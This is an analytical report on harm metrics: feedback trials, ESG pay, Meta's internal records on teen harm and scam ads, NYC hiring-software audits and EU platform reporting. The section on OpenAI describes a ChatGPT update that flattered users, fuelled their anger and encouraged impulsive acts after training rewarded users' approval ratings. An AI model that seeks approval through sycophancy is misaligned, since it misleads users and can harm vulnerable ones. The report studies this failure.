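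## Trials of feedback, targets and pay inside organisations

Many companies track harm on dashboards, which show staff the latest figures. It is easier to test whether these figures change what people do than to test the effect of a law, because an organisation can choose at random who sees them. Random choice makes the staff who see the figures similar at the start to those who don't, so any later difference in behaviour is probably due to the figures.

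### Doctors who see their own figures

Researchers have run hundreds of these trials in health care, where they call the method "audit and feedback". Someone measures a doctor's, nurse's or pharmacist's work, compares it with a standard, and shows them the result. A doctor might get a letter showing that 40 percent of their patients with colds received antibiotics, compared with 10 percent at the best local clinics.

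The latest version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review from an international network that summarises medical research, covers 292 randomised trials found in searches up to June 2020. Most tried to change how doctors prescribe drugs or order tests. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback on a yes-or-no outcome, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. With that improvement, doctors who had followed a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients would follow it for about 63.

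A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. The average gain was 6.2 points when the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials. Even 6.2 points may overstate the effect of feedback alone, because more than half of the groups in the trials also received staff training, and feedback had larger effects when it was combined with more additions of this kind. The trials measured what doctors did, so the gains help patients only if the recommended practice is good for them.

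The reviewers then looked for features that the more successful trials had in common:

| Feature of the feedback | Effect on practice |
|---|---|
| A person's own figures instead of their team's | Larger |
| Comparison with top performers or a benchmark | Larger |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | No clear difference |
| Involvement of a colleague the person already knows | Larger |
| Discussion as well as a written report | Larger |
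| An action plan with specific advice | Larger |
| More indicators | No clear difference |
| Repeated feedback | Smaller |

The last row is surprising given what the previous version, from 2012, found. According to *Feedback GAP*, a report on a primary care trial, that version found that feedback worked better when it was repeated, when it came from a supervisor or senior colleague, and when it included explicit targets and an action plan. *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions* reports that the 2012 version covered 140 trials and found a larger median improvement, 4.3 points.

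Most of these comparisons are indirect, between trials that used a feature and trials that didn't, and those trials also differ in other ways. For instance, organisers may have repeated the feedback mainly where habits were hard to change, which would make repetition look harmful. The benefit of action plans is also uncertain. *Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions*, a study in intensive care, notes that some later trials failed to reproduce it. The firmest findings come from trials that tested two kinds of feedback against each other. These support comparing people with their peers, and helping them identify the most important problems and act on them.

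A yearly company-wide count of harm lacks most of the features in the table that were associated with larger effects. It covers the whole organisation, arrives in writing, and needn't come with a plan. To get staff to act on the count, a company would probably have to break it down by team or product first.

### Airline captains who know someone is counting

Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2019), in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, ran an experiment with all 335 eligible captains at Virgin Atlantic. From February to September 2014, the airline tracked three ways of saving fuel, which also reduce carbon emissions:

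- **Before takeoff:** the captain redoes a standard calculation once the plane's final weight is known, and loads at most 200 kg more fuel than it requires.
- **In the air:** the plane burns no more fuel than the flight plan projected.
- **After landing:** the captain shuts down at least one engine while taxiing to the gate.

In the year before the experiment, captains had managed these on 42, 31 and 34 percent of flights respectively.

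The researchers randomly assigned the captains to four groups, all of which knew that the airline was measuring their fuel use. The first group got nothing else. The second also received a monthly report at home with their own success rates. The third got the reports plus personal targets, set 25 percentage points above each captain's past rate but capped at 90 percent of flights so that captains could ignore the targets when conditions required. The fourth got reports and targets, and £10 went to charity for each target a captain met that month. Nobody received a personal bonus, because the captains were too strongly unionised for the airline to offer one.

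| Change in success rate, in percentage points | Before takeoff | In the air | After landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only, compared with the period before | +3.3 | +13.2 | +3.8 |
| Additional gain with monthly reports | Slight | Slight | +7.9 |
| Additional gain with reports and targets, with or without charity | +2 to 3 | +4 to 5 | +9 to 10 |

The charity payments didn't change behaviour beyond what the targets had achieved, though captains in that group reported being somewhat happier in their jobs.

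Gosnell and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that feedback works better with personal targets. Their main test compares captains who had targets with all the others, including those who never got a report. When they compared captains who got both targets and reports with those who got only reports, the captains with targets did better by only 1.5 to 2 points on each behaviour, which could be due to chance.

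The effect of monitoring is also less certain than it looks. The researchers estimate that the experiment saved 7,769 tons of fuel, worth about $6.1 million. Only 1,355 tons (17 percent) of that comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups. The rest comes from comparing captains with their own past performance. There was no unmonitored group to compare them with, because the airline and the union insisted on telling every captain about the study.

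That kind of comparison can mislead when behaviour is already changing. Captains were shutting down engines more often before the experiment began, and without an adjustment for this trend, monitoring would seem to have added 12.5 points instead of 3.8. On the in-flight measure, the monitored-only captains were about 24 points above their original success rate in the six months after the experiment, compared with 13 points during it. They may have believed that the airline was still watching, but a gain that grows after the study ends suggests that something else at the airline was also changing.

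Even so, monitoring plausibly had some effect, since the in-flight improvement was large and began when the airline announced the study. By contrast, Tomar found that US factories didn't clearly cut emissions when they first had to report them privately to the EPA. The difference may be that captains knew their employer was looking at individual flights, while factory managers were sending the EPA a total.

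Flight delays didn't increase, and the airline recorded no fuel-related safety incidents. However, the researchers had no detailed safety data, so they couldn't check for small increases in risk-taking. Such increases would fit the multitask model, which predicts that people neglect unmeasured tasks.

### Bonuses tied to environmental and social goals

Companies have tried to get executives' attention by tying part of their pay to ESG measures. Consultancy.eu's *ESG metrics remain key feature of executive incentive plans in Europe* (2026) reports that 94 percent of 300 top European companies still do this. But companies choose whether to do it and which goals to set, so the evidence is observational and much weaker than evidence from a trial.

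In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023) examined the 2020 pay of chief executives at 97 of the largest US companies. Just over half of the companies used an ESG measure. These measures covered only a few of the ways a company affects people, and Bebchuk and Tallarita expect executives to neglect the rest. They also describe ways to meet a target without helping anyone, such as selling a polluting plant to lower emissions or outsourcing the worst-paid jobs to raise average pay.

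Their bigger objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the executives earned their bonuses. To judge that, an outsider needs a clear goal, the result, and enough context to know whether the goal was hard. Nine companies published the result for at least some of their measures, and only one, the power company Exelon, met all three conditions. Its measures were the length and frequency of power cuts, which a utility would track anyway.

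Duke Energy tied executive bonuses to an actual measure of harm, its injury rate. It aimed for 0.37 injuries per 100 employees, which it said matched the 90th percentile of similar companies, and achieved 0.33. But it didn't give its own starting rate, so the executives may have received the bonus without any reduction in the injury rate.

### How often executives hit the targets

Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, collected the results for companies in the S&P 500 from pay reports in the 2023 season. These are the results for annual bonuses:

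| | ESG targets (247 companies) | Financial targets (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded all | 76% | 44% |
| Missed all | 2% | 22% |

Some of the goals would have been easy to meet. Microsoft's board gave its chief executive, Satya Nadella, 110 percent of the amount set aside for culture, diversity and sustainability. One reason it gave was that he had carried out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

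Executives had more trouble meeting targets for injury rates. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, 30 missed one on safety. Companies often take their injury rates from records they must keep for the US workplace safety regulator, so these rates are harder to adjust. The oil and gas company EOG Resources, for example, beat its targets for emissions and spills but missed the one for injuries. These results fit the idea that a target is harder to game when it uses a standard, legally required count. They don't prove it, because the breakdown counts only misses, and safety would also appear often if it were simply a very common target.

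Companies that met all their ESG targets didn't generally get better ESG ratings afterwards. Badawi and Bartlett take this as a sign that the targets were easy, but rating agencies disagree with each other so much that this is weak evidence. The more interesting finding is that shareholders cast more votes against executive pay at companies that met every ESG target, but not at companies that met every financial target.

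The gap between payouts on ESG and financial targets varies. The consultancy WTW's *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025) found that both paid out about equally on average at 871 large companies in Europe and North America. Using the following year's data, WTW's *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continue* (2026) found that annual ESG bonuses in North America paid 128 percent of the target amount, compared with 109 percent for financial bonuses. In France, Glass Lewis' *ESG Criteria in the Compensation of CAC 40 Executives* found that ESG bonuses paid less than their full weighting slightly more than half the time.

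Fornasari and Galasso (2025), in *EGS metrics in CEO compensation*, found that chief executives in the major EU economies almost always hit both their ESG targets and their financial targets. Soft targets may therefore be a problem with bonuses in general. Badawi and Bartlett (2025) extended their own work to 1,719 smaller US companies. Their preliminary results showed that only about 24 percent used ESG pay, and that those that did paid it out less often.

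### Do the bonuses change anything?

Mandated harm metrics might change what AI companies do about harms they can measure precisely. Michaely (2024), in *Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation for environmental and social performance*, found that companies with explicit pay targets did better on measurable outcomes such as emissions. Implicit arrangements didn't work for these outcomes, but they could work better than explicit targets for hard-to-measure ones such as community engagement. IESE's *ESG-linked executive pay*, which describes a study of nearly 4,400 companies in 21 countries, also reports that carefully designed schemes may lower emissions.

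ECGI's *ESG metrics in CEO pay* describes research which found that companies mostly copied their peers' pay measures, and that after adding more measures they faced less opposition from shareholders but did not behave noticeably better.

Even the positive results could reflect companies adopting emissions targets because they already expected emissions to fall. A board that has just approved a cleaner factory, for example, can safely put an emissions target in the chief executive's contract. Emissions would then fall and the bonus would be paid, even though the bonus had no effect. A trial could settle this by choosing at random which executives get the target, but few boards would let a researcher set their chief executive's pay.

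### From pilots to chief executives

The doctors and captains in these trials could change the measured behaviour themselves and had little to lose by doing so. A captain who shuts down an engine while taxiing to the gate earns the same salary, and the airline saves money. The trials therefore show how people respond to a metric when competing incentives are weak.

An executive rarely controls a harm so directly. HEC Paris describes a study of 674 executives at 73 major European companies. The ESG criteria in their contracts carried little weight and fitted their roles poorly. More importantly, reducing a harm may mean giving up revenue, and most of an executive's pay depends on financial results.

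Suppose the head of an AI company has target pay of $20 million, divided like that of the average S&P 500 chief executive in Badawi and Bartlett's data. About $14.4 million would be in long-term awards, usually shares, and about $500,000 would depend on all the ESG measures in the annual bonus. Suppose also that fixing how the company's chatbot responds to users in crisis would delay a release. If the delay lowered the value of the long-term awards by 3.5 percent, it would cost the executive about as much as losing the entire ESG bonus.

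The company could increase the ESG bonus or weaken the financial incentives. Research described in ProMarket found that companies that add ESG measures tend to loosen the link between pay and financial performance. The researchers think this may leave executives freer to work on social and environmental problems. But a bigger bonus also gives executives more reason to argue for an easy target or a narrow definition of the harm.

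The trials probably carry over better to the engineers. An engineer who maintains a chatbot's crisis detector is in much the same position as a doctor who sees their own prescribing figures, because the engineer can look at the cases the detector missed and improve it. Feedback comparing the detector with the best available one could well help. It won't help much if the fix needs more staff or a later release, since executives decide those.

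Executives sometimes accept such costs, as they did when coal mines dug more slowly after the US mine safety rule. But in that case, investors as well as managers could see the safety figures.

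## Internal documents from Meta and OpenAI

Outsiders rarely learn how managers respond when a metric shows harm. Lawsuits, leaks and one company's account of its own mistake have revealed some of these responses at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. No law required the companies to publish most of these metrics, so the documents mainly show how companies handle harm metrics they can keep private.

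The internal documents that have become public are a biased sample. Employees usually leak documents because they think their company has behaved badly, and lawyers pick the ones that help their clients. If Meta's managers had acted on 99 out of 100 warnings, the lawsuits would be about the one they ignored. The documents can show that a company knew about a harm and didn't act on it, but not how often this happens.

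### Half of users, or less than 1 percent of posts

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers ran a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. It asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of problem, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. In slides that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) reported that 51.6 percent of respondents had run into at least one problem in the past week.

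That figure is a poor harm metric because the 22 problems included seeing too many ads and having the app crash. It also probably understates the share of people who had run into any of the 22, since each person answered questions about only five, chosen at random. The answers on specific harms are more useful. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4 percent of girls and 14.6 percent of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) describes a 2021 survey in which 19 percent of users that age reported seeing unwanted nudity or sexual images.

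Meta's public figures look far better. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had removed less than 1 percent of that quarter's content for breaking its rules. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also covers "prevalence", the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.

Much of the gap comes from what each number counts. A photo can make a girl feel worse about her body without breaking any rule, so it counts in the survey but not in the prevalence figure. The survey also counts people, while prevalence counts views. Suppose 0.05 percent of views go to posts that break the rules, and each user sees 2,000 posts a week. On average, a user sees one of these posts a week. If they reach users at random, the share of users who see at least one is

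1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So a company could honestly publish 0.05 percent while most of its users saw something harmful every week.

According to HackerNoon, plaintiffs accuse Meta of using its low figures to present a false image of safety. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader, argued that the gap meant Meta's definitions were off. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, pointed out that the survey didn't precisely define unwanted sexual advances. These are fair objections to treating the survey's percentages as exact counts, but they matter less when comparing two groups' answers to the same question.

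Instagram could make that kind of comparison because it also gave the survey to a "holdout" group, which normally means users who don't receive a company's latest changes. Ordinary users were significantly less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, and more likely to report worries about privacy. The slides' summary mentions no other significant differences on the problems Instagram's teams had worked on that half-year. The survey could have missed improvements of less than a percentage point. Even so, Meta had a controlled estimate of whether its safety work was reducing harm, which regulators almost never get.

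### Who saw the survey

The researcher who wrote the slides planned to present the results to individual teams and repeat the survey about six months later. Some of those teams could have acted on the results. Among users who had recently received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6 percent had received them in direct messages and 93.8 percent from strangers, so limiting who can message teenagers was a fairly clear response.

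Béjar emailed some of the findings to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior executives in October 2021. At a 2026 trial, a whistleblower testified that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*.

The slides don't show what competed with safety, but an earlier experiment suggests advertising revenue may have. In 2020 Instagram tested hiding like counts on posts, after research suggested that getting fewer likes was associated with worse mental health for some teenagers. Platformer reports that state attorneys general alleged Meta estimated that hiding likes would cost it 1 percent of its advertising revenue, and then declined to make it the default. Meta has long maintained that the study's results were inconclusive.

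### Research that Meta allegedly stopped

A company can also avoid a bad number by not collecting it. In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness afterward. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work and didn't publish the result. Meta replied that it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

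The method may well have been flawed, because people who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so and may expect to feel better. But that would be a reason to run a better study, and outsiders can't tell from the cancellation whether the scientists or the lawyers had lost confidence in the project.

In September 2025, current and former employees also alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. That number is some evidence against a general ban on research, but it doesn't rule out interference with individual studies, because lawyers could approve a study after removing the question most likely to produce a damaging answer.

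Meta certainly had the incentive not to measure that comes from legal liability, since plaintiffs used its own survey against it in court.

### What the courts did with the documents

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the platforms, including better age checks and limits on how chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal and that it had been open about how hard it is to find harmful content. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, so the combined $942 million equals about six days of profit. Meta's share price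 fell about half a percent and soon recovered most of the loss.

A larger case followed. A federal judge found that the states' deception claims involved factual disputes and had to go to trial, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. The trial began on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later with more than 50 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The agreement still needed the court's approval. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had already settled the first federal school district case in May, as Tech Oversight Project (2026) noted. (A $25 billion penalty in New Mexico in October was about Facebook privacy, according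 to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), so it belongs to a different dispute.)

The settlement requires Meta to hide like counts for teenagers, which it had previously declined to do by default. Meta must also respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This metric measures speed, and a quick refusal to remove a post might count as a response.

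An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and can take concerns directly to the states. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, but it can ignore the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Chan and Huamani report Béjar's objection that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm".

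The New Mexico verdict punished Meta for the difference between what it knew and what it told the public. A company can reduce that difference by publishing more or by finding out less, so large penalties for deception could discourage internal research.

### Scam ads and the revenue they bring in

The most detailed record of a company weighing a harm metric against revenue concerns scam advertising at Meta. Reuters obtained documents from Meta's finance, safety, engineering and lobbying teams, and the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces its stories. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give the corrected figure.

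Meta's staff also estimated what various outcomes would cost:

| Internal estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" | $3.5 billion every six months |
| Regulatory penalties for scam ads | Up to $1 billion |
| Checking the identity of every advertiser | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
| Possible European and British rules making Meta liable for users' losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

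On these figures, paying the penalties was cheaper than losing the ads. Identity checks could have cost almost $10 billion in the first year, based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Only the possible liability rules could have cost nearly as much. According to a November 2024 document, Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

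Meta executives presented a plan to Zuckerberg in October 2024, then set targets to cut the share of revenue from banned ads to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 6 percent by the end of 2026. But according to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

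To meet the first target, Meta had to remove ads worth 2.8 percent of revenue, almost 19 times the reported limit. The target and the limit are compatible if legitimate ads filled most of the freed space, or if other teams removed most of the ads. Otherwise, Meta had given the team a harm target it could not meet within the limit.

Meta's automated systems banned an advertiser only if they estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged likely scammers more for ads. Stone said the higher prices were intended to make them less competitive, and that in tests, scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly. According to plaintiffs cited by Tech Oversight Project (2025), Meta's systems automatically deleted self-harm posts only if they estimated at least a 94 percent chance that a post broke the rules.

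High thresholds protect honest advertisers and users from mistakes. Meta now publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that are correct. In mid-2026 it was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. But a company can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations and leaving more harmful posts up.

### A team that halved the harm

In 2024 Meta calculated that 19 percent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. It set up a team that cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. According to a late-2024 document, the team was then "asked to pause" because of a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent.

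Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg didn't order its disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Whatever the reason, the rise and fall are decent evidence that the team's work had an effect, but not proof, because Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies around the same time.

The China team had almost everything that made feedback work for doctors and airline captains. It could see the figure, knew how to improve it and did so quickly. But it didn't get to decide whether the work was worth the lost revenue. In May 2025, a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind a new surge in banned ads. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high."

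### Search results cleaned for regulators

Japanese regulators checked for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff worked out which celebrity names and other keywords people used to find scams there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads. Eventually, they went four days without finding any. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't introduce the mandatory identity checks that Meta had feared.

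Stone told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, because the ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. That means the removals did reduce harm to some extent. But the staff said they aimed to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and they later used the same method in other countries. A scam that used different keywords could stay up without affecting the regulators' test. This is a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law, and the method worked because Meta could predict the searches.

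Taiwan demanded more, requiring Meta to verify all advertisers and threatening a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. The government says investment scam ads fell by 96 percent over the past year, though it also built an ad-scanning system and a fraud-reporting portal. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification alone immediately cut scam ads by up to 29 percent.

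However, Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries. According to one document, revenue had moved there and "this would go for harm as well." As with US power plants, this displacement means the fall in the local count probably overstates the benefit.

### The update that users liked too much

OpenAI's best-known internal failure involved a harm it wasn't measuring before release. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

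OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Before release, the model generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which compared the ratings and usage of a small group given the new version with those of other users. But some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

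OpenAI had to choose between several encouraging numbers and a few people's unease. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the tests used the same ratings among other measures. This made them a poor way to find out whether training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people.

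OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try updates early. It also said it would block releases for problems like deception or unreliability, even when it can't measure them precisely and A/B tests look good.

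That last promise addresses the failure directly, but it doesn't specify how bad a result has to be or who decides. It's also hard for outsiders to verify. In a list of questions for AI companies, Georgetown Law (2025) asks how often safety reviews have overridden commercial priorities in the past year. OpenAI's answer would be better evidence of whether the promise had changed anything than another description of its release process.

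OpenAI's account is useful partly because the company published it within a week, while Meta's documents mostly came out through lawsuits and leaks. But it is still OpenAI's version of events, and it describes user approval as the main competing pressure without discussing whether anyone worried about revenue, rivals or a delayed release.

### Counting users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures much closer to a harm metric. It estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the first two figures represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

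These are counts of users who may be in trouble, and most of them could have had the same problems without ChatGPT. How well the chatbot responds is more relevant to the company's own conduct. OpenAI said its updated model gave the desired response in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. It also said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI both measured these problems and changed its product, but its account can't establish which led to the other.

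Georgetown Law criticised the estimates because OpenAI didn't clearly explain its definitions or method, and didn't commit to regular updates. OpenAI warned that future figures might not be comparable with these.

With a problem this rare, a small change in the detector could outweigh a real change in users. Suppose 0.05 percent of users are in crisis and the detector finds all of them, but it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. The company would report about 0.15 percent. If engineers then halved the false alarms, the reported rate would fall to about 0.10 percent. The company could announce that crises had fallen by a third even though the number of users in crisis hadn't changed. To avoid this, it would have to run the old and new detectors on the same conversations and publish both results.

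## Reporting rules for hiring software, online platforms and self-driving cars

Meta and OpenAI mostly chose their own harm metrics and could keep them private. Some other companies that make or use automated systems have had to publish figures for years. California has collected them from self-driving car tests since the mid-2010s, Germany began requiring reports on illegal posts in 2018, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. The evidence from these rules is weaker than that from mines, because there was usually no independent record of the harm before the rules took effect. But it shows what can go wrong when companies have to count something new.

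### A bias audit with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for differences by race and sex, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

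The main number is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

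If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. This can miss bias among the top scorers, where it matters most. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

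Wright and colleagues had 155 students look, as job seekers would, for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, and outsiders can't see how much weight each gives it. A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

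An employer might also have done the audit and kept it private. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. So employers with the worst results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, and the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

### What the published audits contain

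Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by November 2024 and found 116. Slightly more than half included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the 13 distinct reports from the earlier study, 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because those reports contained about 30 ratios each, and the "slightly more than half" includes any audit with even one ratio below 0.8.

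Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave these applicants out of the ratio. In the example above, another 30 people might have applied without stating their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40/130, or 31 percent, and the ratio would be 0.62. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all the missing people belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

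The law lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores will tend to give every group a ratio near 1, whatever the tool does to real applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Of the audits, 54 percent had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor compares each group with the group the tool selects at the highest rate.

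The audits can't show whether the tools became fairer after the law took effect. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors replaced the old version with the new one at the same web address, and the reports rarely made clear whether the tool itself had changed.

### An agency that waited for complaints

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This works better for overcharging than for biased software, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell that the employer used a software tool, let alone that the law covered it.

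In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

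The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money, more staff and a tougher commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes may get more employers to publish audits. But the department still can't punish an employer under this law for a low impact ratio, so stricter enforcement could produce many more audits without making any tool fairer.

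### How a complaint form changed the count

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to publish reports every six months on complaints about illegal content, such as hate speech and threats. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported 264,818 complaints, YouTube 214,827 and Facebook 886, although Facebook had far more German users than Twitter.

The complaint totals differed mainly because the companies designed their forms differently. Twitter and YouTube added a NetzDG option to the menu people already used to report a post. Facebook built a separate form that was harder to find and counted only the complaints that came through it, so its total left out anyone who used the ordinary "report" button under the same post. The law required companies to count complaints but let them decide how people could make one, so the totals depended more on the design of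 the forms than on the amount of hate speech.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing a report that left out complaints made through its ordinary channel. Facebook earned that much revenue in about 15 minutes. The fine would have been the same even if Facebook had handled every complaint perfectly.

NetzDG also required platforms to remove clearly illegal posts, usually within 24 hours, and allowed fines of up to €50 million. Any change in what the platforms removed is therefore more likely to have come from the duty to remove posts than from the reports.

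### Standard templates and two sets of numbers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced most of NetzDG in 2024 and requires much more detail. When a platform removes or restricts something, it must give the user a "statement of reasons". The statement covers the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to appeal (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). The platform also sends the statement to a public database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023 (*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, 2025).

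Platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals. At first they used their own formats, so the Commission introduced standard templates in July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports to use them, from eight large platforms, against 630 million statements in the database. The two sources should roughly agree. These are the numbers of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, in the second half of 2025:

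| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell which figure was right for any platform, or why the figures differed. Some platforms may count differently in the two places, and separate teams may prepare the figures. X sent the database almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and later took a median of 31 days to submit each statement. It said it made nearly all its decisions without automation, even though it had supposedly made them on the day the content appeared.

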